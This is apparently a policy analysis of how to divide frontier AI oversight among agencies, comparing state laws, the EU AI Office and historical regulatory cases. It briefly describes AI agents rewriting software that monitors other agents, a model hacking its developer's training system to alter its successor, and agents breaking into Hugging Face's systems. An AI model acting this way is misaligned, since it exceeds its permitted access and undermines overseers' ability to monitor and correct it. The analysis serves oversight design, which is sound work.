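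Bias from promoting the industry would be harder to measure, because the industry is so small that there would be few decisions to compare. The most useful evidence would be a record of each time the Secretary overruled the safety staff, including the reasons and any export deal at stake. Congress could require this record from the start.

The offshore merger will provide evidence sooner. The Interior Department carries out more than 12,000 offshore inspections a year, so researchers could compare violations per inspection and the resulting penalties before and after July 2026. If enforcement fell while rigs became no safer, that would support separating safety regulators from officials who want more drilling. If enforcement held steady, the case against Commerce's dual mission would be weaker. The new bureau's director must report to the Secretary on the inspection programme by July 2027,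 but an outside body such as GAO would be a better judge of the results.

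## Whether several agencies can share information, staff and responsibility

Separate agencies may judge more honestly than a single regulator but still make bad decisions, because each sees only part of the evidence. The second disagreement is over how much this would weaken a divided design, and whether the extra checks would make up for it.

Access to Mythos spread unevenly through the government. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that CISA, which helps defend the country's critical infrastructure, still couldn't use the model weeks after its release. Getting classified intelligence to the people who evaluate models could also be harder than collecting it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the government has the intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers, but it doesn't yet have workable clearances and data-sharing arrangements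 for using them in model evaluations.

Dividing work among agencies can also leave some dangers untested. Suppose one agency tests models for hacking ability and another examines how far developers have automated their own research. A model's ability to hack its developer's training system and alter its successor falls under both subjects, so each agency could reasonably expect the other to test for it.

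Some evidence suggests that duplicate demands are costly for companies. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, by Xiong, Wang and colleagues, linked overlap among agencies to higher compliance costs for contractors in Chinese public-private partnerships. Frontier developers can bear higher compliance costs than most contractors, so the effect on them may be smaller.

A single agency doesn't guarantee clear requirements either. In 2022 Congress told CISA alone to define which cyber incidents critical infrastructure companies must report. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there was still no settled definition four years later.

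### Chains and backups

Small losses build up when a finding has to pass through several offices, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a finding must go from the office that receives reports to the testers, then to the standard-setters, and then to officials who can stop a model. If each handover succeeds 90 percent of the time and the failures are unrelated, the finding reaches those officials about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A single authority would have the same three handovers, but between offices that share a boss and a computer system. If each of those succeeded 97 percent of the time, the finding would arrive about 91 percent of the time.

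The political scientist Martin Landau made the opposing case in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He began with a flight whose pilot landed safely despite a faulty rudder by using other features of the aircraft. Airliners are reliable because they carry more equipment than they need, and Landau thought that government reformers who cut all duplication were removing the same protection. He wrote that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) applies this passage to weapons programmes.

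If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). As Doran explains in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, the engineering argument for redundancy assumes that the parts have independent risks of failure. A second engine, for example, is little help if both engines have the same contaminated fuel.

Two reviewers of the same AI model may well miss the same faults, because they might use the same benchmarks, hire from the same few labs and depend on the developer for the same access to the model. Suppose that, out of 100 faults, 10 are invisible to both reviewers, and each reviewer also misses 10 of the other 90. Each then misses 20. If their misses among the 90 are independent, both miss the 10 invisible faults and about one more, or 11 percent, compared with 4 percent if all their errors were independent.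 In general, two reviewers who each miss a share *p* of faults, with a correlation of *ρ* between their errors, both miss *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 20 percent, that is 4 percent with no correlation, 12 percent with a correlation of 0.5, and 20 percent when the errors always coincide and the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

Reviewers can also become less careful when they know somebody else is checking. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) uses game theory to study agencies that choose their own policies and levels of effort. In this model, several agencies can be less effective than one, because each may leave the work to the others. If knowing that a colleague was checking raised each reviewer's miss rate from 20 to 45 percent, the pair would together miss about 20 percent, the same as one careful reviewer, who would cost half as much.

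Ting also found that duplication helps most when the agencies want something different from the politicians who assign the work, and less if even one agency shares the politicians' aims. A Congress that trusted CAISI to look for dangerous models would gain less from a second tester than a Congress that suspected both testers of leniency. Duplication can also be unnecessary if politicians can take the job away from an agency that does it badly. The nine-year limit in ARI's blueprint might put some of the same pressure on a regulator, although one that sympathised with the industry might not mind losing its powers.

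Landau's argument supports having more than one agency do the same job. A design that gives standards to one body, testing to another and disclosures to a third has no backup for any of these jobs, and it has more difficult handovers.

The table combines the invented figures on the assumption that an assessor must first find a fault and that the finding must then be passed on at all three handovers.

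| Design | Fault found | Finding reaches officials | Fault found and reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| One authority, one assessor | 80% | 91% | 73% |
| Several bodies, one assessor | 80% | 73% | 58% |
| Several bodies, two independent assessors | 96% | 73% | 70% |
| One authority, two independent assessors | 96% | 91% | 88% |

One authority with two assessors does best here, but two teams under the same boss are the least likely to make independent errors. If their errors overlapped as in the 100-fault example, the authority would catch 81 percent.

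Better handovers would help the divided design even more. If recipients had to acknowledge every finding, senders would notice each failure and could try again. With one retry at the same chance of success, each handover would succeed 99 percent of the time, and several bodies with two independent assessors would catch 93 percent of faults. A retry wouldn't help if the law prohibited sharing the information.

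Congress doesn't usually create overlap with such calculations in mind. Doran attributes much of it to congressional committees, which have overlapping jurisdictions and gain influence by creating and protecting their own programmes. The resulting overlap may not cover the work that most needs a second check.

### A sudden jump in automated research

A developer's AI agents might direct 20 percent of its research computing in one month and 60 percent in the next, while the share of the agents' work that people review falls from 40 percent to 5 percent. A rule like ARI's would require the developer to report the change within days.

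The figures could mean that the agents have taken over routine debugging, or that they are designing the next model with little supervision. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Somebody therefore has to examine what the agents are doing inside the company.

In a consolidated design, the report could go like this:

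1. The reporting office reads it alongside the developer's last examination, which had already criticised thin human review.
2. Examiners ask the developer for its logs the next day, and testers ask for the model.
3. Within two weeks they learn that most of the new work is debugging, but that the agents have also rewritten software that monitors other agents.
4. The standard-setters draft a requirement for people to approve such changes, while the head of the authority decides whether the danger justifies an emergency order.

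This is fast because every step uses the same file, but it depends heavily on the reporting office, which reads the file first. If that office decides that the agents are only debugging, nobody else may ever examine the figures.

In a divided design, the same report would take a longer route:

1. The disclosure office has no testers, so it can't tell whether the figures are alarming. Its lawyers check whether the statute allows it to send trade secrets to another agency.
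2. The testing agency receives the figures and makes its own request for the model. The developer asks whether this is part of the disclosure office's inquiry or a new one.
3. The testers discover the rewritten monitoring software, but the current standards don't mention it. They send their finding to the standards agency without calling it a violation.
4. The standards agency asks for the logs in a different format and begins work on a rule. If the danger is urgent, it must also persuade whoever holds the emergency power, who has not seen any of the evidence.

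By then the developer may have trained another model. Congress could speed this up by requiring the developer to send its report to all the agencies at once. The testers would no longer have to wait for the disclosure office to notice the problem, and if one agency did nothing, another could ask why. The drawback is that there would be more copies of a sensitive document.

### Northern Rock and the question of who was in charge

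Britain divided financial oversight among three bodies in 1997. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual banks, the Bank of England monitored the stability of the financial system and could make emergency loans, and the Treasury handled legislation and public money. A memorandum of understanding set out their roles, and their representatives met in a standing committee.

Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, borrowed much of its money from financial markets rather than from savers. Those markets froze on 9 August 2007. The three bodies were discussing the bank's problems by 14 August, but they had not arranged a rescue when the BBC reported on 13 September that Northern Rock had asked for emergency support. Savers began queuing to withdraw their money the next day, in the first run on a British bank for more than a century. The government stopped the run on 17 September by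 guaranteeing deposits.

*The run on the Rock*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee's report of January 2008, put the main blame on Northern Rock's directors but also found that the FSA had failed badly as a supervisor. The committee criticised the three authorities for not planning how to announce their support for the bank, and wanted clearer leadership among them. The National Audit Office later reported that the authorities had known since 2004 that their arrangements for a failing bank needed work.

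The three bodies shared the basic warning within days, so responsibility was a bigger problem than information sharing. All three knew about a gap and later about the crisis, but none of them closed the gap or clearly led the response. The earlier failure of supervision, however, happened inside the FSA, where having one agency write rules for banks, check compliance and punish violations hadn't produced good supervision.

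The committee recommended reforming the three-way system rather than dismantling it. Parliament later went further and abolished the FSA. Since 2013 the Bank of England, which lends to banks in emergencies, has also supervised their safety. A separate Financial Conduct Authority oversees how firms treat customers and markets, and a statute requires the two regulators to coordinate. The closest lesson for frontier AI is that officials who can stop a model should already know the people who test it, and that one named official should lead in an emergency.

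### A recommended limit that took 42 years to become law

American workplace safety regulation is closer to the proposals that would have CAISI produce the science while other officials regulate. In 1970 Congress created the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), now part of the health department, to do research and recommend exposure limits. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), in the Labor Department, decides whether to make those limits binding, and a separate commission hears employers' appeals.

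Workers breathe crystalline silica dust when they cut stone or concrete, and it causes lung disease and cancer. In 1974 NIOSH recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air. OSHA adopted that limit in 2016 and estimated that the new rule would save more than 600 lives a year.

The handover between departments explains only part of this delay. In 2012 GAO reported that OSHA's standards had taken more than seven years on average, and that one had taken 19. GAO attributed the delays to demanding procedures, changing priorities and strict court review of OSHA's rules. NIOSH can make a recommendation largely on health evidence, but OSHA must show that a risk is significant and that employers can feasibly reduce it, and a merged agency would have had to show the same. GAO also found a coordination problem, and recommended that OSHA and NIOSH work together more consistently so that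 OSHA could make better use of NIOSH's expertise.

Mine safety law deals with the handover more directly. When NIOSH formally recommends a mining standard, the Labor Secretary has 60 days to propose it, refer it to an advisory committee, or publish the reasons for doing neither. This duty to respond can stop an agency from ignoring a finding, but it doesn't make the agency act quickly. In 1995 NIOSH recommended halving the limit on coal dust from 2 milligrams per cubic metre to 1, and the mine safety agency took until 2014 to adopt a limit of 1.5.

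The separation has also left the regulators dependent on another department's choices. In April 2025 the health department announced it would lay off most of NIOSH's staff. The mine safety agency then postponed enforcement of its new silica rule for coal mines by four months, partly because of the upheaval at NIOSH.

Having an outside scientific body still had some value, because for four decades anybody could compare OSHA's legal limit with the stricter one that government scientists recommended. If the scientists had worked for OSHA, it might have left their recommendation unpublished. A frontier AI law could preserve this benefit by letting CAISI publish its recommended standards, and reduce the delay by giving the regulator a deadline to adopt each one or explain why it won't.

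### What coordination tools can do

Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argued in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) that overlapping responsibilities are common in American government and that coordination is often more practical than merging agencies. The tools they examined include requirements to consult another agency or answer its comments, written agreements between agencies, joint rules, and coordination by the White House.

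The best-known success in sharing responsibility is a joint rule issued in 2010 by the EPA, which regulates greenhouse gases from cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates fuel economy. It let carmakers satisfy both agencies with a single national fleet. But a joint rule doesn't guarantee that both agencies have checked it. When the two agencies loosened the standards in 2020, the highway agency did the modelling and analysis for both, and the EPA's technical staff were not fully involved, according to a 2021 report by the EPA's inspector general.

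Mandatory consultation between agencies can be quicker than its reputation suggests. Federal agencies must consult wildlife officials about projects that could jeopardise endangered species. Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li examined more than 88,000 of these consultations from 2008 to 2015 and found that the typical one finished well within the legal time limit. They also found that no project had been stopped or extensively altered because officials found it would jeopardise a species. Agencies may have improved their projects early to avoid an objection, or officials may have been reluctant to object.

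Written agreements are easy to make and easy to ignore. Britain's three financial authorities had one in 2007. White House coordination can settle disputes quickly, but it doesn't ensure that technical findings have much influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision to impose export controls on Mythos and Fable as a struggle among the President's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, but its evaluations seem to have had little effect. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which formally made the decision, so having testers and decision-makers in the same department wasn't enough to ensure that the tests informed the decision.

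Freeman and Rossi relied mostly on examples, and nobody has a good general estimate of how often these tools work. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on procedure, drew on their work in 2012 when it urged agencies to coordinate more systematically and evaluate the results. For frontier AI, the most promising tools are a joint definition of a reportable incident and a duty to answer each finding by a deadline. Both are specific enough for Congress to check whether agencies comply.

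### Whether there are enough experts to share

All of these arrangements need staff who can understand the findings they receive. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Regimes with weak leadership or too few resources and experts were less effective at getting companies to comply.

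CAISI is very small for its task. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly 100 employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Transformer reports that this is more than three times CAISI's staff, so CAISI would have about 30 people at most. The available budget figures show a similar gap.

| Budget for CAISI | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation for 2026 | Up to $10 million |
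| The 2026 appropriation plus a temporary government loan | About $15 million |
| House science committee's bill, 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal version | $26 million |
| The President's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for all its assigned tasks | $84 million |

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's funding at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's figure is higher, at a little over one-sixth, because it includes the loan. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget.

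In June the committee's members agreed that $20 million might be too little, but they put off the decision. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million and then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many critical technical experts CAISI could hire.

Federal pay is another constraint. IFP's estimate uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the general federal scale in Washington in 2025. Benefits and other costs bring the total to about $350,000 per technical employee. CAISI's $15 million would pay for 43 technical employees if the agency spent nothing on computing or outside contracts. Special hiring authorities allow higher salaries, and IFP thinks CAISI will need them for senior researchers.

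CAISI has struggled to keep its leaders. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department confirmed the departure to Axios. The head of NIST has been acting director since. NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, updated on 30 September, listed six teams, none of which was hiring. Employees must also be American citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco, which further limits a small pool of candidates.

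These figures are a reason for agencies to share one team. If three agencies each hired ten technical specialists at IFP's estimated cost, they would together spend $10.5 million a year, more than CAISI's whole appropriation. Each group of ten would still have to cover cyberattacks, biology, autonomous research and any new area that emerged. The agencies would also bid against one another for the same candidates.

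But the same events show the danger of relying on one small office. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to White House officials in June about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, complained in August that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. NIST still posts CAISI's draft guidance and some of its work on Chinese models, but when CAISI's public test results became scarcer, no other federal body with comparable expertise took over the job.

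Britain provided some of the missing backup. The two countries' institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July and found that its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by CAISI. A second capable team can evidently find things that the first did not report. It is doubtful that the United States could staff two such teams on the present budget, but plausible that it could on $84 million.

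### Measuring what gets lost

Congress could test handovers between agencies before a real emergency. Officials would send realistic mock reports, including one about a jump in automated research, through the agencies without warning the staff. They would record when each office received the report, whether its staff understood the danger, and how long the report took to reach someone who could act. Running the same exercise inside one department would show whether consolidation saves time. Britain's experience suggests adding a deadline for fixing any problems the exercise finds.

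The invented figures are only a rough guide, but with them, several bodies with two independent assessors would catch as many faults as one authority with a single assessor if each handover succeeded 91 percent of the time. The required rate would be 94 percent if the assessors' errors overlapped as in the example of the 100 faults. A real comparison would also have to account for the cost of the second team and for any false alarms. If each team wrongly objected to 10 percent of sound safety frameworks, and their errors were unrelated, at least one team would object to 19 percent of them.

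Researchers could measure how often two teams miss the same faults by planting known faults in test models and giving the models to both teams. If each team alone missed 20 percent of the faults, a joint miss rate near 4 percent would show that the second team was adding a great deal, while a rate near 20 percent would show that it was adding almost nothing. The researchers could also tell the teams in half the trials that somebody else would check their work. If the teams missed more faults in those trials, Congress would have reason to worry about the problem Ting described and to score each team on its own results.

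## How California, New York, Illinois and the European Union allocate the functions

Three American states and the European Union have already decided who does what under their frontier AI laws. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the EU could not fine companies for breaking them until 2 August 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's will take effect in stages over 2027 and 2028. The limited experience so far therefore comes mostly from California and the EU.

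The state laws share most of their definitions. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, meaning those that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. The states define catastrophic risk by almost the same levels of death, injury and damage as the July FRONTIER Act.

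Each statute lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including danger thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights. The developer decides what to promise on each subject. A weak cyber threshold would therefore be lawful in all three states, as long as the developer described it honestly and kept to it.

### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) described it as a new baseline for transparency. Developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. They have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell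 the police or another suitable authority. Large developers also send the office a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, by suing a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. The violations are failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the framework. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to them.

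California separates transparency from enforcement. The state's emergency office may pass incident reports to other state agencies, but the statute doesn't require it to send them to the attorney general. Whistleblowers can go directly to the attorney general, so the lawyers who decide whether to sue might hear about a problem from an employee without seeing what the company told the emergency office.

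A third body, the Department of Technology, must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year from 2027. These include the definitions of a frontier developer and a frontier model but not that of a reportable incident, an omission that mattered within the law's first year.

SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to check whether developers follow their frameworks. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. According to CSIS, lawmakers added a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote.

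### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it was not specific enough. The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it close to California's law and gave "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority" to the state's financial regulator, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

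A new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will administer the law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to this office. Large developers must also file a statement naming their owners and a contact, and renew it every two years. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so the public will know which developers consider themselves covered. It will recover its costs from those developers in proportionate shares.

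The only penalty the office can impose itself is a fine of $1,000 for each day that a developer's ownership statement is missing or false, after notice and a hearing. For more serious violations, the attorney general has to sue and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The office must consider sending incident reports and risk summaries to the attorney general, which links the two slightly more closely than in California.

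New York comes closest of the three states to a consolidated design, because a single office writes rules, receives reports and can punish some failures. But its rulemaking power is strongest over disclosure. The office may demand more information, such as details of what happened after an incident, and may require developers to send it their frameworks. The law does not clearly let it decide how dangerous a model may be. The office might partly do so by insisting on clarity, since a New York framework must describe "in detail" how a developer handles each subject, while a California framework need only describe the developer's approach.

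New York has no audit requirement either. According to CSIS, an early version of the bill required audits and protected whistleblowers, but legislators dropped both provisions. The office will depend heavily on what the companies choose to tell it.

### Illinois

Illinois went furthest on assurance. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to ISACo's *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires every large developer to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance each year. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material departures and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. The conflict-of-interest rules match those for compliance audits in the July FRONTIER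 Act.

This is only compliance assurance, so an auditor would have no duty to object to a weak threshold. The law firm Akerman compared the approach to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose what they are selling and leaves buyers to judge it.

Illinois also does little to supervise the auditors. They need relevant expertise but, unlike the IVOs in the federal bills, no licence. State officials may not see everything the auditor found, because the developer must send them only a redacted copy of the report, and the clause that lets them ask for access applies to a version "with redactions". If an auditor described a security failure in a passage that the developer then removed as too sensitive, the attorney general would have to notice the gap and press for the missing text.

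Illinois connects incident reporting to enforcement more closely than California does. Developers have 72 hours to send an incident report to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, and both must review it. The attorney general can seek the same penalties as in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Under the law, large developers must file an ownership statement and pay a fee from 1 January 2027. They must publish a framework from 1 January 2028. They must also hire an auditor from that date, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large developers if that is later.

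### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. The most demanding duties apply above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, and the AI Office can also designate a smaller model it considers dangerous enough. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 and about fifteen more between the two thresholds.

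The EU AI Act requires developers of these models to evaluate each model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and tampering. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with advice from companies, academics and campaigners, sets out the details. A developer that doesn't sign must show another way of complying. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed.

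The code goes further than the state laws in several places. It requires an outside evaluation of a model unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. It also sets reporting deadlines by type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for lesser harm to people, property or the environment.

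The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write formal technical standards. Their work so far has concentrated on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, so the code of practice takes the place of formal standards for frontier models.

The EU's AI Office both checks compliance and punishes violations. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published by Lawfare, describes three escalating powers. The office can demand documents, then obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and then require the developer to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

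The EU's design is largely consolidated for frontier models, though outsiders do much of the drafting, but it is divided for AI as a whole. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that national authorities police other AI systems and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. This division could cause trouble when a company builds a product on another company's model. If a hospital's diagnostic tool gives dangerous advice, the fault might lie in the tool, which a national authority supervises, or in the underlying model, which the AI Office supervises.

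| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the standard** | The developer, on subjects listed in the statute | The developer; a state office can add disclosure rules | The developer, on subjects listed in the statute | The statute sets broad duties; a voluntary code drafted by experts gives the details |
| **Who checks** | No assigned body | No assigned body | A private auditor each year, for compliance only | The AI Office; the code also calls for outside evaluators |
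| **Who receives reports** | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The AI Office |
| **Who penalises** | Attorney general, through the courts | Attorney general, through the courts; the office for ownership filings | Attorney general | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for ownership filings | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
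| **Start date** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

### The incident that nobody had to report

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, California said the incident fell below SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, loss of control of a model or theft of its weights is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can be reportable even if nobody is hurt, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

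New York and Illinois copied these definitions, so their laws would probably have missed the incident too. The EU's code might well have covered it, because the code includes serious cybersecurity breaches even without injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act also left out the actual-harm requirement.

A narrow definition can be fixed only if someone has the power to change it. California's emergency office can't widen the definition, and the Department of Technology's yearly review doesn't cover it. New York's office may be able to require extra reports by regulation, without waiting for the legislature. This is evidence for giving the body that receives reports some power over what companies must report, but not for having the same body write safety standards or test models.

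California's leaders responded to the year's incidents by revisiting the state's AI safety laws. In August, OpenAI itself asked for amendments to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

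The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would have the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and collect reports on more kinds of incident. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These remain proposals, but Newsom had already signed two bills that begin to build an assurance system. SB 813 creates a framework for IVOs, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

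Within a year of SB 53 taking effect, California was proposing to add both functions the law had left out. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, still argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The Hugging Face incident doesn't refute that view, because the law failed at transparency itself. It didn't collect a report that officials plainly wanted, and a better definition might have been enough to get it.

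### Enforcement so far

Outsiders can't yet count the incidents that developers have reported in California. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the emergency office doesn't have to produce its first annual summary until 1 January 2027. That summary will combine and anonymise the cases. New York's first summary is due a year later and Illinois's a year after that. Investigations are usually confidential, so a lack of public announcements is poor evidence that the attorney general has done nothing.

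One dispute shows how hard enforcement may be. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour because the company had rated the model's cyber capability as high, and that OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

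A developer that writes its own framework can be the first to interpret any ambiguities in it, and California has no examiner to review that interpretation. Under Illinois's law, an auditor would have had to decide whether OpenAI had departed from its framework and explain why. OpenAI would have chosen the auditor, but the public would have had a written judgement that it could dispute.

The EU required developers to comply from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't open formal investigations, order changes or impose fines until August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). During that year, the AI Office mostly received information from developers and discussed their risk management with them in what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". The office has had its full powers for four months, which is very little time to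 investigate a frontier developer and hear its defence.

Before it had those powers, the Commission used an older law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, in a case that seemed urgent. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over sexually explicit images made with the Grok chatbot. An institution that enforces several laws can sometimes act before its newest one is ready. American agencies have similarly used export controls, with less predictable results for the companies.

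European standards-setting has run late. The Code of Practice was due by 2 May 2025 and appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before developers had to comply with the duties it explains. CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for the standards on high-risk systems. Agreeing on technical requirements with hundreds of participants would be slow whoever organised it, so neither delay is much evidence for or against dividing the functions. But the EU could start supervising frontier models on time partly because it had a code to use in place of formal standards.

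New York and Illinois will charge developers for the cost of oversight, while California's SB 53 contains no such fee. There is little evidence about staffing, but regulators and companies seem to be recruiting from the same small group. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) is the Carnegie Endowment's study of how to implement SB 53. By the time it appeared in November, one of its writers had joined California's emergency office, another had joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers had gone to OpenAI.

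Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as an arrangement in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and government bodies verify what they claim. The statute does leave the design of safety practices to companies, but it gives no state body the power to inspect a developer or test its model. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs stronger evaluation and better reporting of serious incidents, and they treat the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. SB 53 has already been of some use for that purpose, since its most visible gap helped to shape the November recommendations.

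### How much of this applies to a federal regulator

The lessons about reporting should transfer best. A federal office would receive similar documents from the same companies, and the definitions that failed in California would fail at the federal level too. Each state also lets its agency accept compliance with a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own, although New York would still want a copy of every report. Illinois would accept the substitute only if the federal law also required independent audits. A federal statute that met these conditions could give developers a single main reporting office without Congress overriding the state laws.

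State enforcement is a less reliable guide for federal law. Voters in all three states elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so a governor who wants to protect a developer can't dismiss the official who might sue it. The President, however, can dismiss the federal Attorney General. Copying the states' division into federal law would therefore keep the offices separate but lose much of the independence that makes the separation valuable.

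The states' experience also provides little evidence about testing for the gravest dangers. No state agency has the federal government's classified knowledge or secure laboratories, so if a state struggled to judge a model's biological capabilities, Congress would learn little about how well the Energy Department would do.

The AI Office is the closest existing model for a single federal authority, so its record over the next two or three years will be informative. But most of the leading developers it supervises are American, so it is under less pressure to protect a home industry than a Commerce regulator would be. Even if the AI Office proves strict, an office reporting to the Commerce Secretary might not be as strict with companies whose exports the department promotes. Any slowness in the AI Office's work may partly reflect the difficulty of supervising companies based abroad.

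The federal proposals differ most sharply on whether the body that sets binding safety standards should also judge how well they work. None of the four arrangements tests this yet. The states have no binding minimum standards to judge. The EU has broad duties and a code, but its enforcement is too recent to show whether the AI Office will admit that the code it relies on is too weak.

Comparing the three states may sooner answer a narrower question, whether incident reports should go to every responsible body at once or to one that can alert the others. California's emergency office need not share an incident report, New York's must consider sharing it with the attorney general, and Illinois's attorney general receives it directly. If Illinois acts on incidents faster than California does, that would suggest that reports should go to every responsible body at once. Researchers would have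 to account for Illinois's audits, which will give its attorney general a second source of evidence that California's lacks.

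## Why penalties need a grant of power from Congress

California's attorney general can sue a developer for ignoring its own safety framework because the state legislature wrote that power into SB 53. Congress has given no federal official a comparable power over frontier AI safety. The President can't create that power by assigning the job to a different agency, so neither a single regulator nor several could penalize anyone until Congress grants it.

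### An agency starts with no powers

A federal agency may do only what a statute allows. The usual citation for this rule is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Louisiana Public Service Comm'n v. FCC* (1986). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wanted state regulators to use its methods for depreciating telephone equipment when they set prices for calls within a state, but Congress had kept those calls outside the FCC's authority. The Court considered only where Congress had placed the responsibility, not whether the FCC's policy was wise. It held that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers that power.

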